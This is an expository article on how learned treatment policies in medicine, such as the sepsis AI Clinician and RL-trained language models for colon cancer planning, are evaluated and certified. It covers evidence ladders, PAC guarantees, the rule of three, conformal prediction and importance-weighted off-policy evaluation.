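# Assurance and verification of learned treatment policies in healthcare

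## Learned treatment policies and how they reach patients

A learned treatment policy is a rule, fitted to data, that maps a patient's recorded state to a treatment and is applied again as the patient's condition changes. Researchers have built such rules for dosing fluids in sepsis, setting ventilators, controlling anaesthesia and delivering insulin. Most come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm seeks the best outcome over a whole course of decisions, even if another choice would look better at the next step. The method suits medicine because treatment is also a course of decisions, in which a clinician gives a dose, watches what happens, and doses again.

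Evidence about a learned policy is hard to gather because the policy may contain hundreds of separate instructions, and the effect of each depends on what the patient received before it. A conventional drug trial, by contrast, compares one treatment with another.

### A running example: the AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. In septic shock, its most severe form, intravenous fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, so patients also need vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, puts hospital mortality in septic shock at over 40%. It describes the traditional treatment as setting a fixed target for mean arterial pressure (above 65 mmHg), giving fluids until they bring no further improvement, and then giving vasopressors if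 the shock persists. Clinicians still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors, and a single pressure target probably does not suit every patient.

In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to that dispute in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built the AI Clinician from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one US teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the country. Their set-up supplies most of the field's vocabulary.

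The *state* is the summary of the patient that the rule takes as input. The AI Clinician starts from 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorts the readings into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group is one state. The *action* is the treatment, which is one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The lowest level of each is none. The *time step*, the interval between decisions, is four hours. The *outcome* (called the reward in the technical literature) is scored +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

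A *policy* assigns an action to every state. Here it amounts to a list of 750 entries, each naming one of the 25 dose pairs. The *clinicians' policy* is the pattern of choices that produced the historical records; technical papers call it the behaviour policy. The *policy value* is the average outcome, on a stated scale, if everyone treating a given population followed a given policy. In symbols,

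V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where π is the policy, E the average over patients, rₜ the reward at step t, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less (0.99 for the AI Clinician). Leaving the discount aside, a policy under which 10% of patients die has a value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, and each percentage point of mortality is worth two points of value.

To find a good policy, the researchers first counted how often patients in state s who received action a turned up in state s′ four hours later. Those frequencies, written T(s′ | s, a), form a patient model, that is, a mathematical account of how a patient's state responds to treatment. An algorithm called policy iteration then begins with a random policy and works out the expected result of each action in each state:

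Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s′) + γV(s′) ],

with the sum running over all possible next states s′, R(s′) the reward on arriving there, and V(s′) the value of carrying on from there. It switches every state to the action with the highest Q, recomputes, and stops when nothing changes. The result is the best policy for the table of frequencies. Whether it is also the best policy for patients depends on how well the table describes them.

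Several of these choices were criticised. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to a critique by Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accepted that four-hour time steps are coarse and called them a first compromise between the available data and the speed at which patients change. They defended using 90-day survival rather than a nearer target such as blood pressure, because earlier trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and because treatments that improve a short-term measure can worsen later survival. They also cited as a safety feature that the algorithm may choose only among actions that clinicians took fairly often. By their count, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly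 a third, clinicians had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

### From predicting to deciding

Most artificial intelligence in intensive care performs the simpler task of prediction, especially the early detection of patients who are getting worse, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. A risk score uses data from one moment to estimate the probability of an outcome such as death. The editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* notes that clinicians then know a patient is in danger but not what to do about it. Fluid treatment requires a series of decisions, each taking into account how the patient responded to the last.

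Researchers can check a risk score by seeing whether about a fifth of the patients it rated at a 20% risk of death died. They cannot check a policy this directly, because the records show what happened after the dose the clinician gave, not what would have happened after the dose the policy recommends. The difficulty grows with each treatment step. In the second set of hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, but they would have received them 30% of the time under the AI Clinician's recommendations. By hour eight or twelve, patients treated that way from the first hours would be in different conditions from the patients in the records, and the next recommendation would be based on less data.

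*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a narrative review, distinguishes predictive generalisation, where a model stays accurate in a new population, from policy generalisation, where it stays accurate in the states patients reach once the new policy has changed their treatment. Policy generalisation is harder to achieve and to test. The 2019 reply on the AI Clinician illustrates the difference. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million virtual patients under the clinicians' policy, and the patient model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in reality. The fit was close, but nobody could run the same comparison for the AI policy, because no hospital had treated patients under it.

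### Why the learning happens on records

Zhao notes that most reinforcement learning in healthcare is *offline*, meaning that it works from fixed records and tries nothing new, because an algorithm learning to dose vasopressors by trial and error would have to try doses on sick people to find out which are bad. The exceptions are settings where a mistake does little harm. Phone apps that prompt people to walk more, for example, can randomise their messages many times per person, a design called a micro-randomised trial, and learn as they go.

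Offline learning avoids experimenting on patients, but it relies on records of past treatment. Clinicians chose the recorded doses for reasons that the record only partly captures, and an algorithm that searches for high-value actions may choose rare ones, for which the data offer the least support. The entries can also be inaccurate, since an "action" in an electronic record may be an order that no nurse carried out. Conservative learning methods keep a policy close to recorded practice, which reduces guesswork beyond the data but does not recover the clinicians' missing reasons.

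### Language models as treatment policies

Learned policies have taken more forms since the AI Clinician. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to plan first-line treatment for colon cancer (*Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, October 2026). They used the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, and kept 142 of them for testing.

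The AI Clinician's whole policy would fit on a few sheets of paper, but a language model's policy can't be listed that way. Its state is a transcript containing a one-line summary of the patient, followed by everything the model has requested and received so far. Its action is free text, which a fixed program converts either into requests for items in the record, such as a biomarker or the stage of the disease, or into a final treatment recommendation. The model has five turns. A second language model, GPT-5.2, then compares the transcript with the treatment and reasoning that the patient's own oncologist documented. It awards up to five points each for information gathering, choice of treatment and reasoning. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus 0.4 if the model never reached a recommendation and minus 0.2 if it broke the required format.

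In this exercise, the questioning proceeds step by step and ends in a single treatment decision. The patient's condition does not change over time, and the recommended drugs have no effects, so the system is a borderline case of a treatment policy. Its reward measures agreement with one oncologist's plan rather than patient survival, and Chen and colleagues regard that plan as one of several defensible choices.

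Training raised the average reward of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B from 0.339 to 0.609. GPT-5.2, answering the same cases without special training, scored 0.512. Roughly two thirds of the trained model's lead over GPT-5.2 comes from the penalty for running out of turns before committing to a treatment, which happened in about 17% of GPT-5.2's attempts and about 1% of the trained model's. On 34 cases that four oncologists also worked through, the trained model scored 0.600 and the oncologists 0.573. Chen and colleagues call this comparison suggestive because it is so small. When the record lacks the requested item, the lookup program returns the nearest other item without warning that the requested one is missing, a design flaw that would matter in patient care.

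### Three levels of authority

The same policy can be harmless or dangerous depending on who acts on it. Zhao distinguishes between systems that generate hypotheses, systems that support a clinician and systems that control a device, and argues that more immediate and less reversible actions should require more evidence.

A policy used as a *hypothesis for research* does not change anyone's care. For example, a trial could test the AI Clinician's tendency to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor. When a policy is used as *advice to a clinician*, the software displays a dose, and a doctor accepts, changes or ignores it. The treatment patients receive then depends on both the software and the people using it, so an estimate of the policy's own value is not an estimate of the value of the advice. Clinicians can miss a good recommendation because of alert fatigue, or follow a bad one because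 they trust the software too much. A *closed-loop system* measures, decides and delivers treatment without anyone approving each dose, as when an insulin pump sets its own rate from a glucose sensor.

Komorowski and colleagues placed their own system at the bottom of this scale. In 2019 they described it as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use, and said they meant it to support clinicians eventually. *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, a later study protocol from Imperial College London, describes a plan to run the software in real time in four British intensive care units to see whether it works reliably there.

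A follow-on study, listed in a trial registry as MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, includes questions asking clinicians whether they would change their prescription because of the suggested dose and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. A doctor can reasonably answer no to both, because the dose may be too unconvincing to adopt but not alarming enough to stop. In that case, the patient would receive the dose under a closed-loop system but not under one that only advises the doctor.

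### Verification, validation, certificates and assurance

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the AI Clinician's specification included the rule "never recommend a dose pair that clinicians gave fewer than five times in that state", a short program could check all 750 states. *Validation* means checking that a system meeting its specification does what patients and clinicians need. No program can check this from the policy's list of recommended doses alone, since a common dose may still be wrong. Machine-learning papers often use "validation" more narrowly, to mean scoring a model on data kept back from training or, in "external validation", on data from other hospitals. A policy can pass that kind of validation without evidence that it helps patients.

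A *certificate* is a checkable object, such as a computed bound or a proof, that establishes a guarantee under its assumptions. The list of 750 states with the count beside each recommendation would certify the counts but nothing about survival. Zhao makes a similar distinction for conservative learning algorithms, treating their caution as evidence of statistical behaviour and "not a certificate of clinical safety".

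*Assurance* is the wider work of justifying confidence in a system. It is usually written up as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later used the AI Clinician as its case study.

### How far the evidence reaches

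Zhao arranges the evidence for a policy as a six-rung ladder, in which the higher rungs depend on the lower ones but do not replace them.

| Rung | Central question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Review by the people affected; reasons for the chosen states, actions and outcome |
| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Checks on coverage, confounding, missing data and changes over time |
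| Estimation | Does the policy improve the expected outcome? | Several estimates from past records, with their uncertainty, set against simple baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible change? | Subgroups, altered assumptions, shifted and worst-case conditions |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in real clinical work? | Silent trials (live data, with the output hidden from the treating staff), micro-randomised trials, controlled rollout |
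| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Monitoring, response to drift, repeat audits |

A project can fail before any learning begins if its reward is poorly specified. A policy rewarded for short hospital stays may learn to discharge patients too early. Zhao argues that if modest changes to the reward produce a very different policy, the specification is at fault and the study has not identified a best policy. He also warns against writing absolute clinical prohibitions as large negative rewards, because an optimiser can offset the penalty with gains elsewhere.

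Most of the literature is at an early stage. Zhao finds many policies but few tested interventions. In acute care, researchers typically train policies on one or two intensive-care databases and then compare estimated returns. Zhao's review is targeted and gives no counts. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, a systematic review, gives counts, but for artificial intelligence of every kind, including risk scores. Of its 1,263 studies, 74% remained in early development and 25 (2%) had reached clinical integration.

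A retrospective study can rule out a policy with poor support before any patient is treated under it, and Zhao regards such a study as an early result rather than a failed trial. He objects to papers that describe a high estimated return as a clinical improvement, and he proposes that every study name the highest rung it has reached. For the AI Clinician in 2018, that rung was estimation from past records. The estimate favoured its policy over the clinicians', and the policy was further tested on records from other hospitals.

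## Why numerical guarantees are asked for, and what one states

The estimate in favour of the AI Clinician came from patients whose doctors had treated them in their own way. Before a hospital acts on such an estimate, an ethics committee, a regulator or the hospital's own safety board has to decide whether it is good enough. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) proposes that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, at a stated level of confidence, that it improves on the status quo. The case for this rule rests on five premises, all open to reasonable objections.

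### The argument for a number

The argument for numerical guarantees begins with the fact that some harm from treatment is permanent. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, argues that a flaw in a policy has worse consequences than a flaw in a predictor, because a policy recommends or gives treatment. Yet clinicians can reverse many treatment decisions. For example, a nurse can turn down a vasopressor infusion within minutes. Zhao asks for less evidence when a decision can be reversed. The premise of permanent harm still applies fully to policies like the AI Clinician's, where a series of individually correctable doses can end in a death.

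A learning algorithm could discover which doses are harmful by giving them. Steier objects that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment to thousands of patients while an algorithm settles on an answer. The ban on unsafe exploration still allows ordinary clinical trials, where the organisers already have some reason to think the treatment tolerable, the participants have consented, and a committee can stop the trial. But some evidence must exist before the first patient is treated, and it cannot come from using the policy.

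A policy that departs from current practice will also act where there are few records, as the AI Clinician's does in nearly a third of its states. Zhao points out that millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state. Designers can restrict a policy to common actions, but even a sequence of common actions becomes rare as it gets longer. If clinicians agree with the policy half the time at each four-hour step, only about one patient in 64 will have received its recommendation at all six steps of a day. Because the size of the database doesn't show how little evidence there is, someone has to calculate the uncertainty.

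A learned treatment policy should be compared with standard care, including its errors, because patients who do not receive the policy still receive that care. Critics of numerical guarantees point out that clinicians work without them. An intensive-care doctor is not asked for a bound on mortality before a first shift, and a doctor's reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a neural network. This objection supports the comparison with standard care, but two differences weaken it as an argument against guarantees. Standard care already has measured results, and one doctor's mistaken habit affects that doctor's patients, while the same software may run in every hospital that buys it. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give this repetition at scale as a reason to control harm explicitly.

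Finally, whoever approves the policy needs to know the size of the effect and its uncertainty to weigh benefit against risk. Suppose two policies each have an estimated mortality reduction of two percentage points, but the plausible range is a one-point to a three-point reduction for the first and a six-point increase to a ten-point reduction for the second. "Improves survival" describes both estimates, but most committees would treat the two policies very differently. Zhao adds that developers should decide in advance how uncertainty will affect whether the system recommends, defers, asks for more information or calls a human.

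Regulators approve drugs without mathematical proof that they work, and often without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. But a drug does reach the market with an estimated effect, a confidence interval and a comparator. About half the drugs that enter the final phase of trials fail, although each had a plausible rationale. The comparison with drugs supports asking for numerical evidence that a learned treatment policy works, rather than insisting on proof.

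Numbers can also give false precision. Zhao warns that a mathematical worst case offers "false comfort" when it leaves out the change that occurs at deployment. Omitting the number does not solve this problem, because a committee that approves a policy on general impressions relies on the same assumptions without noticing them. But the objection still applies whenever someone quotes the number without the assumptions.

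The most serious objection to requiring numerical guarantees is that it delays adoption. If a policy would cut mortality from 20% to 18%, a hospital network that treats 10,000 such patients a year would have 200 avoidable deaths for every year it waits. If the policy would instead raise mortality to 22%, early adoption would cause 200 extra deaths a year. Weighing these errors requires an estimate of how likely each is, so the potential harm from delay is a reason to quantify. It is also a reason not to demand near certainty, and to accept weaker evidence for limited, supervised use than for general use.

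### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a statement that a named quantity stays within a limit for a given population, at a given confidence level and under stated assumptions. Here is an invented example: "With 95% confidence, 90-day mortality among adults with septic shock at these four hospitals would be at least one percentage point lower under policy P than under current care, provided that the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and survival, and that practice has not changed since the records ended."

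The *quantity* is 90-day mortality. A guarantee about mortality in intensive care would be a different claim, because a policy could result in patients dying on the ward instead of in the unit.

The *comparator* is current care at the same hospitals, but much of the theory uses the best achievable value instead. Steier surveys PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, under which a policy's value is within a margin ε of that best value with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a guarantee does not establish an improvement on current care, which might be even closer to the best.

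The *population* is adults with septic shock at four named hospitals. Zhao wants every claim to specify its site, population, workflow and degree of authority, because a treatment policy that works in one hospital may fail in another with different staffing or documentation.

The *confidence level* describes the method. If researchers repeated the whole exercise on fresh sets of records, the bound would be correct at least 95 times in 100, as long as the assumptions held. The 95% is not the probability that the assumptions hold. Higher confidence is fairly cheap. In Steier's general template, the number of patients required grows in proportion to

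(coverage factor) × (complexity of the problem) × (a power of the number of steps) × 1/ε² × log(1/δ).

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about one and a half times as much data, whereas halving the margin ε takes four times as much. The coverage factor measures how well the records cover the states that the new policy would visit. If the records miss some of those states, the factor is infinite, and more data of the same kind does not help.

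The other parts of a guarantee are meaningful only if its *assumptions* hold. Steier gives the example of a bound derived for outcomes that depend linearly on known patient features. A developer who applies it to features from an arbitrary deep network gets a number that looks just as authoritative but may be wrong. Bounds computed from past records and proofs on a patient model have their own assumptions.

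### Averages and the patients inside them

If 10,000 patients have a mortality of 20% under current care, 2,000 of them die. If 1,800 die under a new policy, mortality is 18%, and the policy value on the AI Clinician's scale rises from 60 to 64.

Now suppose that 500 of these patients, or 5%, share a condition that makes the new doses dangerous, and that their mortality rises from 20% to 40%. Deaths among them go from 100 to 200. Deaths among the other 9,500 fall from 1,900 to 1,600, a rate of about 16.8%. The overall figure is still correct:

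0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 16.8% ≈ 18%.

A guarantee on the average could be valid here even though the policy doubled mortality in one group. Once someone has identified that group, its 500 patients can stay on current care while the rest follow the policy. In that case 1,700 patients would die, fewer than if everyone stayed on current care or everyone followed the policy.

A *subgroup guarantee* would expose the problem, but it rests on less data. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.8 percentage points for 10,000 patients with 18% mortality, and about ±4.3 for 500 patients with 40% mortality. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of groups. If researchers compute a separate 95% interval for each of 20 subgroups, they should expect about one to miss the true value. To keep the overall chance of any miss at 5%, they need roughly 99.75% confidence for each interval. Zhao adds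 that a noisy comparison showing no difference between groups is not evidence that the policy affects them equally. Researchers also cannot compute a guarantee for a group whose defining feature is missing from the data.

### Harm to one patient

Even a uniform subgroup can contain people the treatment helps and people it harms. Jin and Egami imagine a treatment that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A rule that maximises the average outcome would treat everyone. A guarantee for individuals would limit how often the rule treats someone who would have done better without treatment.

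Data cannot fully reveal how often a new treatment harms patients who would have done better on the standard one. Suppose that 80% of similar patients survive on the standard treatment and 82% on the new one. Out of 100 patients, the new treatment may save two and harm nobody, or it may save all 20 who would have died and kill 18 of the 80 who would have lived. Both possibilities give 82% survival, and even an enormous randomised trial could not distinguish them, because each patient receives only one of the two treatments. The data show only that the harm rate is between 0% and 18%.

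Jin and Egami work within this limit. Their procedure treats a new patient only if a statistical test gives enough evidence against the hypothesis that treatment would make the outcome worse. Since nobody observes harm directly, the test uses observable stand-ins for it. The resulting guarantee is

P(the rule treats the patient, and treatment makes the outcome worse) ≤ α,

where α is a limit that the user chooses. Among m new patients, the expected number harmed is at most αm. The probability covers the chance in drawing the original data as well as the new patient, so there is no separate confidence level. It also applies to all patients, treated or not. With α at 5% and a rule that treats one patient in ten, the guarantee would permit harm to half of those treated.

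In a randomised experiment, where the chance of treatment is known, the guarantee holds for any sample size and requires no model of the outcome, but the new patient must come from the same population. With ordinary records, it is approximate and the data must contain the causes shared by treatment and outcome. The guarantee covers only a single choice between treating and not treating, with a good or bad result, which is much simpler than repeated dosing over days.

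*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to repeated decisions. It begins with four imaginary patients who face surgery or medication at two time points. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but does worse than medication for half the patients on average. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter. The paper's algorithm subtracts a penalty for estimated harm from each outcome and looks for the policy with the highest adjusted total.

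To estimate the harm, they must assume a correlation, ρ, between the outcomes that the same patient would have under the two treatments. No data can reveal it. In the version with normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

Φ( −d / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) ),

where d is the average advantage of the treatment, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations under each option, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the advantage is 1 and both standard deviations are 2. If ρ is 0, the treatment harms about 36% of patients. If ρ is 0.9, it harms about 13%. Li and colleagues recommend reporting results over a plausible range of ρ. Their definition also compares outcomes within a single time step, which fits poorly with a system like the AI Clinician, whose only outcome comes at 90 days.

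### Rule violations and the rule of three

A limit on rule violations avoids the problem of the unseen alternative because staff can directly check rules such as a maximum dose or a minimum blood pressure. A low violation rate does not establish that patients survive more often, since a policy can obey every rule and still choose poor doses. Many algorithms limit only the expected amount of violation, which Zhao considers insufficient when a rare violation is severe. For example, an average limit of one hour of low blood pressure per patient allows one patient to have 100 hours if 99 others have none.

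Often the count is zero. Suppose a hospital treats 300 patients under a policy and sees no serious harm. If the true rate of harm is p and the patients are independent, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If none of 300 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 patients without an event, nearly twice the number of admissions Komorowski and colleagues used to build the AI Clinician. Few prospective studies approach that size.

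Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. Drug-safety researchers also use it to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. Finding no liver events among them would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The investigators expected some liver events in such patients even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. The rule gives an upper limit on the total rate of an event, including cases the treatment did not cause.

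The calculation also applies to subgroups. A sample of 300 patients would include about 15 from a group that makes up 5% of the population. If none of the 15 came to harm, the exact upper bound on the rate of harm in that group would still be 18%.

A count of zero also depends on how hard anyone looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* includes questions about how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. For a treatment policy, n must be the number of patients, not decisions. Three hundred patients with 18 dosing decisions each produce 5,400 decisions, but decisions about the same patient are not independent, so dividing 3 by 5,400 would give a misleadingly low limit on harm. Similarly, after a software update, patients treated under the old version count towards n for the new one only if the change could not have affected the risk.

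Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic for making decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. If none of the 300 patients suffered any of ten kinds of harm, the upper limit for each kind is 1%, and adding the limits gives 10%. Applying the rule to all ten kinds together gives a limit of only 1%. The rule also skews comparisons between treatments, because a treatment with a long record will have a lower limit than a new one even if both are equally safe.

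*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior knowledge of the risk. It argues that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when used in later calculations. The Bayesian estimate depends on the starting assumption. After 300 patients without an event, one common "uninformative" starting point gives an average estimate of 0.33%, and another gives half that. Both are well below 1%, the upper limit of what the data reasonably allow. A safety board can use that limit to decide whether a risk is tolerable, but should not use it to calculate the expected number of injuries when weighing the drawbacks of delay.

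### Policy certificates

The rule of three can be applied only after patients have received the policy. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that gives bounds before each new course of treatment, or *episode*. It outputs the policy it will follow, an interval for that policy's expected return (its average total reward), and a limit on how far that return falls below the best possible policy's. With probability at least 1 − δ, all these statements are correct for every episode. A doctor who finds the lower end of the interval too low can take over.

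The algorithm starts from a table of frequencies like the AI Clinician's, together with the average reward r̂ recorded for each action in each state. It then works backwards from the last step and computes two values:

upper(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) × upper(s′) + ψ(s, a)

lower(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) × lower(s′) − ψ(s, a)

P̂ is the recorded frequency, and ψ is an allowance for error that shrinks as the same state-action pair occurs more often. The algorithm picks the action with the highest upper value in each state. The certificate is the interval between the lower and upper values at the patient's starting state.

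These intervals can be far too wide to use. In the main version of the algorithm, one component of ψ is 45SH²φ², where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps, and φ² shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n observations. With 750 states, 25 actions, 18 steps and 95% confidence, each action in each state would need about 150 million observations before that component fell to 1, the largest reward possible in a single step. The AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions, at 18 decisions each, would supply an average of about 16. A certificate based on these intervals would range from the worst possible result to the best. Dann and colleagues also give a version with tighter intervals in an appendix, but the calculation shows how few observations are left for each action in each state when patients are described in detail.

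The method assumes a finite number of states and actions, and that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A second version lets the results vary with a patient's background, but only linearly. Dann and colleagues tested that version in a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps. They changed the mix of backgrounds after two million of the four million episodes. The policy's true shortfall jumped, and the certificates widened with it (correlation 0.94). This is evidence that certificates can warn of a change in the patients, though two million practice episodes would be impossible in intensive care.

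The algorithm also learns by exploring. It chooses the action with the highest upper value, which steers it towards actions it knows little about, the behaviour that guarantees were meant to prevent. Dann and colleagues do not restrict this exploration, but they show how poor the expected return might be so that a person can intervene. Under Steier's version, nobody deploys the policy until the certificate meets a tolerance fixed beforehand. Even then, the certificate covers only the expected return, not the outcome for the next patient, which Dann and colleagues say cannot in general be predicted accurately.

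### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* does give a range for an individual outcome. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect their blood pressure to fall by 10–15 mmHg. In the "split" version of the method, researchers fit any prediction model to one part of their data, then apply it to a second part, the calibration patients, and list the sizes of its errors. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 95%, they use the 95th smallest error as the margin on either side of each new prediction.

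If the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information, then the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the chosen margin. This holds even if the prediction model is poor, though a poor model produces wide intervals.

That 95% is an average over everyone who might come to the clinic. Barber and colleagues note that the doctor's statements could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet the target. If under-25s make up 4% of patients and the statements are right for 99% of the rest, the overall rate is about 95%.

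Earlier work showed that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 95% coverage for each patient given their exact characteristics unless its intervals are infinitely long on average. With continuous measurements such as weight and blood pressure, practically no two patients match exactly, so the data cannot rule out different outcomes at one particular combination of values. A researcher can avoid this limit by assuming that similar patients respond similarly, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

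Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker target, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. Intervals with 99.5% overall coverage achieve it, because even if every miss fell in one such subgroup, the miss rate there would be at most 0.5% ÷ 10% = 5%. These intervals are much wider than ones with 95% overall coverage, and they proved that no method can do essentially better for *all* such subgroups at once. Researchers can do better when they restrict the requirement to a limited family of groups, such as patients who are similar on some measure, but someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which groups matter. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes continuing work on such relaxed targets.

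Exchangeability can fail when a method moves between hospitals or studies. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, applied four conformal procedures to patients from a different cohort. The target coverage was 95%, but the best procedure reached 85.3%, even though some corrected for differences between the cohorts.

A new treatment policy can break the assumption by itself, because the calibration patients were treated under the clinicians' policy. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) develops intervals for a new patient's long-term outcome under one policy, using records from another. How useful such an interval is depends on the outcome. For a measurement like blood sugar, it could be narrow enough to guide care. But if the outcome is survival or death and a sepsis patient has a 20% risk of dying, any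 interval with a 95% chance of being right for that patient has to include both.

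## Estimating benefit from past patient records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates one policy's value from data collected under another. Researchers can give extra weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy, or fit a model that predicts how every patient would have fared under it. These approaches assume that the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome.

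### Importance weighting

Suppose clinicians gave a drug to one in five patients in a certain state, and a new policy would give it to all of them. The patients who received the drug stand in for the whole group, so each of them counts as five. Statisticians call this importance weighting, or importance sampling. Over a course of T decisions, a patient's weight is a product with one ratio per decision:

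w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / b(a_T | s_T)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action a in state s, and b(a | s) is the probability that clinicians would choose it. The estimated policy value over n patients is

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the total outcome of patient i. If the new policy always picks one particular action in each state, a single disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero.

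The method needs no model of how patients respond to treatment, and it is correct on average if there is overlap and the clinicians' probabilities are right. But the error in any one set of records can be enormous. For example, suppose four patients each had two treatment decisions, and survival is scored 1 and death 0. Two patients received something other than the policy's choice, so their weight is 0. The third survived after receiving the policy's choices, which clinicians made with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, so the weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5. The fourth died after receiving the policy's choices, which clinicians made with probability 0.2 each, so the weight is 1/(0.2 × 0.2) = 25. The estimated survival rate is (5 × 1 + 25 × 0)/4 = 1.25, or 125%. If the fourth patient had survived, it would have been 750%.

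Researchers also have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities, and mistakes matter most when those probabilities are small. If clinicians choose an action 2% of the time and the fitted model puts it at 1%, the weight doubles. In *Position*, a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that the fitted probabilities tended to be least accurate where they were smallest. Recalibrating the model, a standard correction, made the largest weights even larger. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) describes a simple safeguard, mixing the fitted model with a 5% share of uniformly random choice. With 25 possible actions, that would stop any single ratio from exceeding 500.

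### Weighted importance sampling and effective sample size

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V̂ = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For the four patients above, this gives 5/30, or 17% survival. The estimate now stays within the range of the observed outcomes and usually varies much less from one set of records to another, but it is biased in small samples. With only one patient in the records, the weight cancels out, and the estimate of the new policy's value is just that patient's outcome under the clinicians' care. The bias shrinks as the number of matching patients grows.

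*EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of simulated sepsis patients, acknowledges that the method still struggles when the two policies differ a lot. The study uses a *per-decision* version, which multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that point. This helps when rewards arrive during treatment, but it can't help a system like the AI Clinician, whose only reward comes at the end.

Effective sample size shows how much information survives the weighting. The usual formula is

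ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If 100 patients have weight 1 and one patient has weight 100, the effective sample size is 200²/10,100, or about 4. In the four-patient example, it is 1.4. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, found an effective sample size of about 94 among 44,894 patients, or 0.21%. This was 1/48 of the study's threshold and ruled out importance weighting as a method of evaluation.

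A large effective sample size is less conclusive than a small one. The formula uses only the weights of patients in the records, so the result can be large even when the records happen to lack the rare patients who would have had huge weights.

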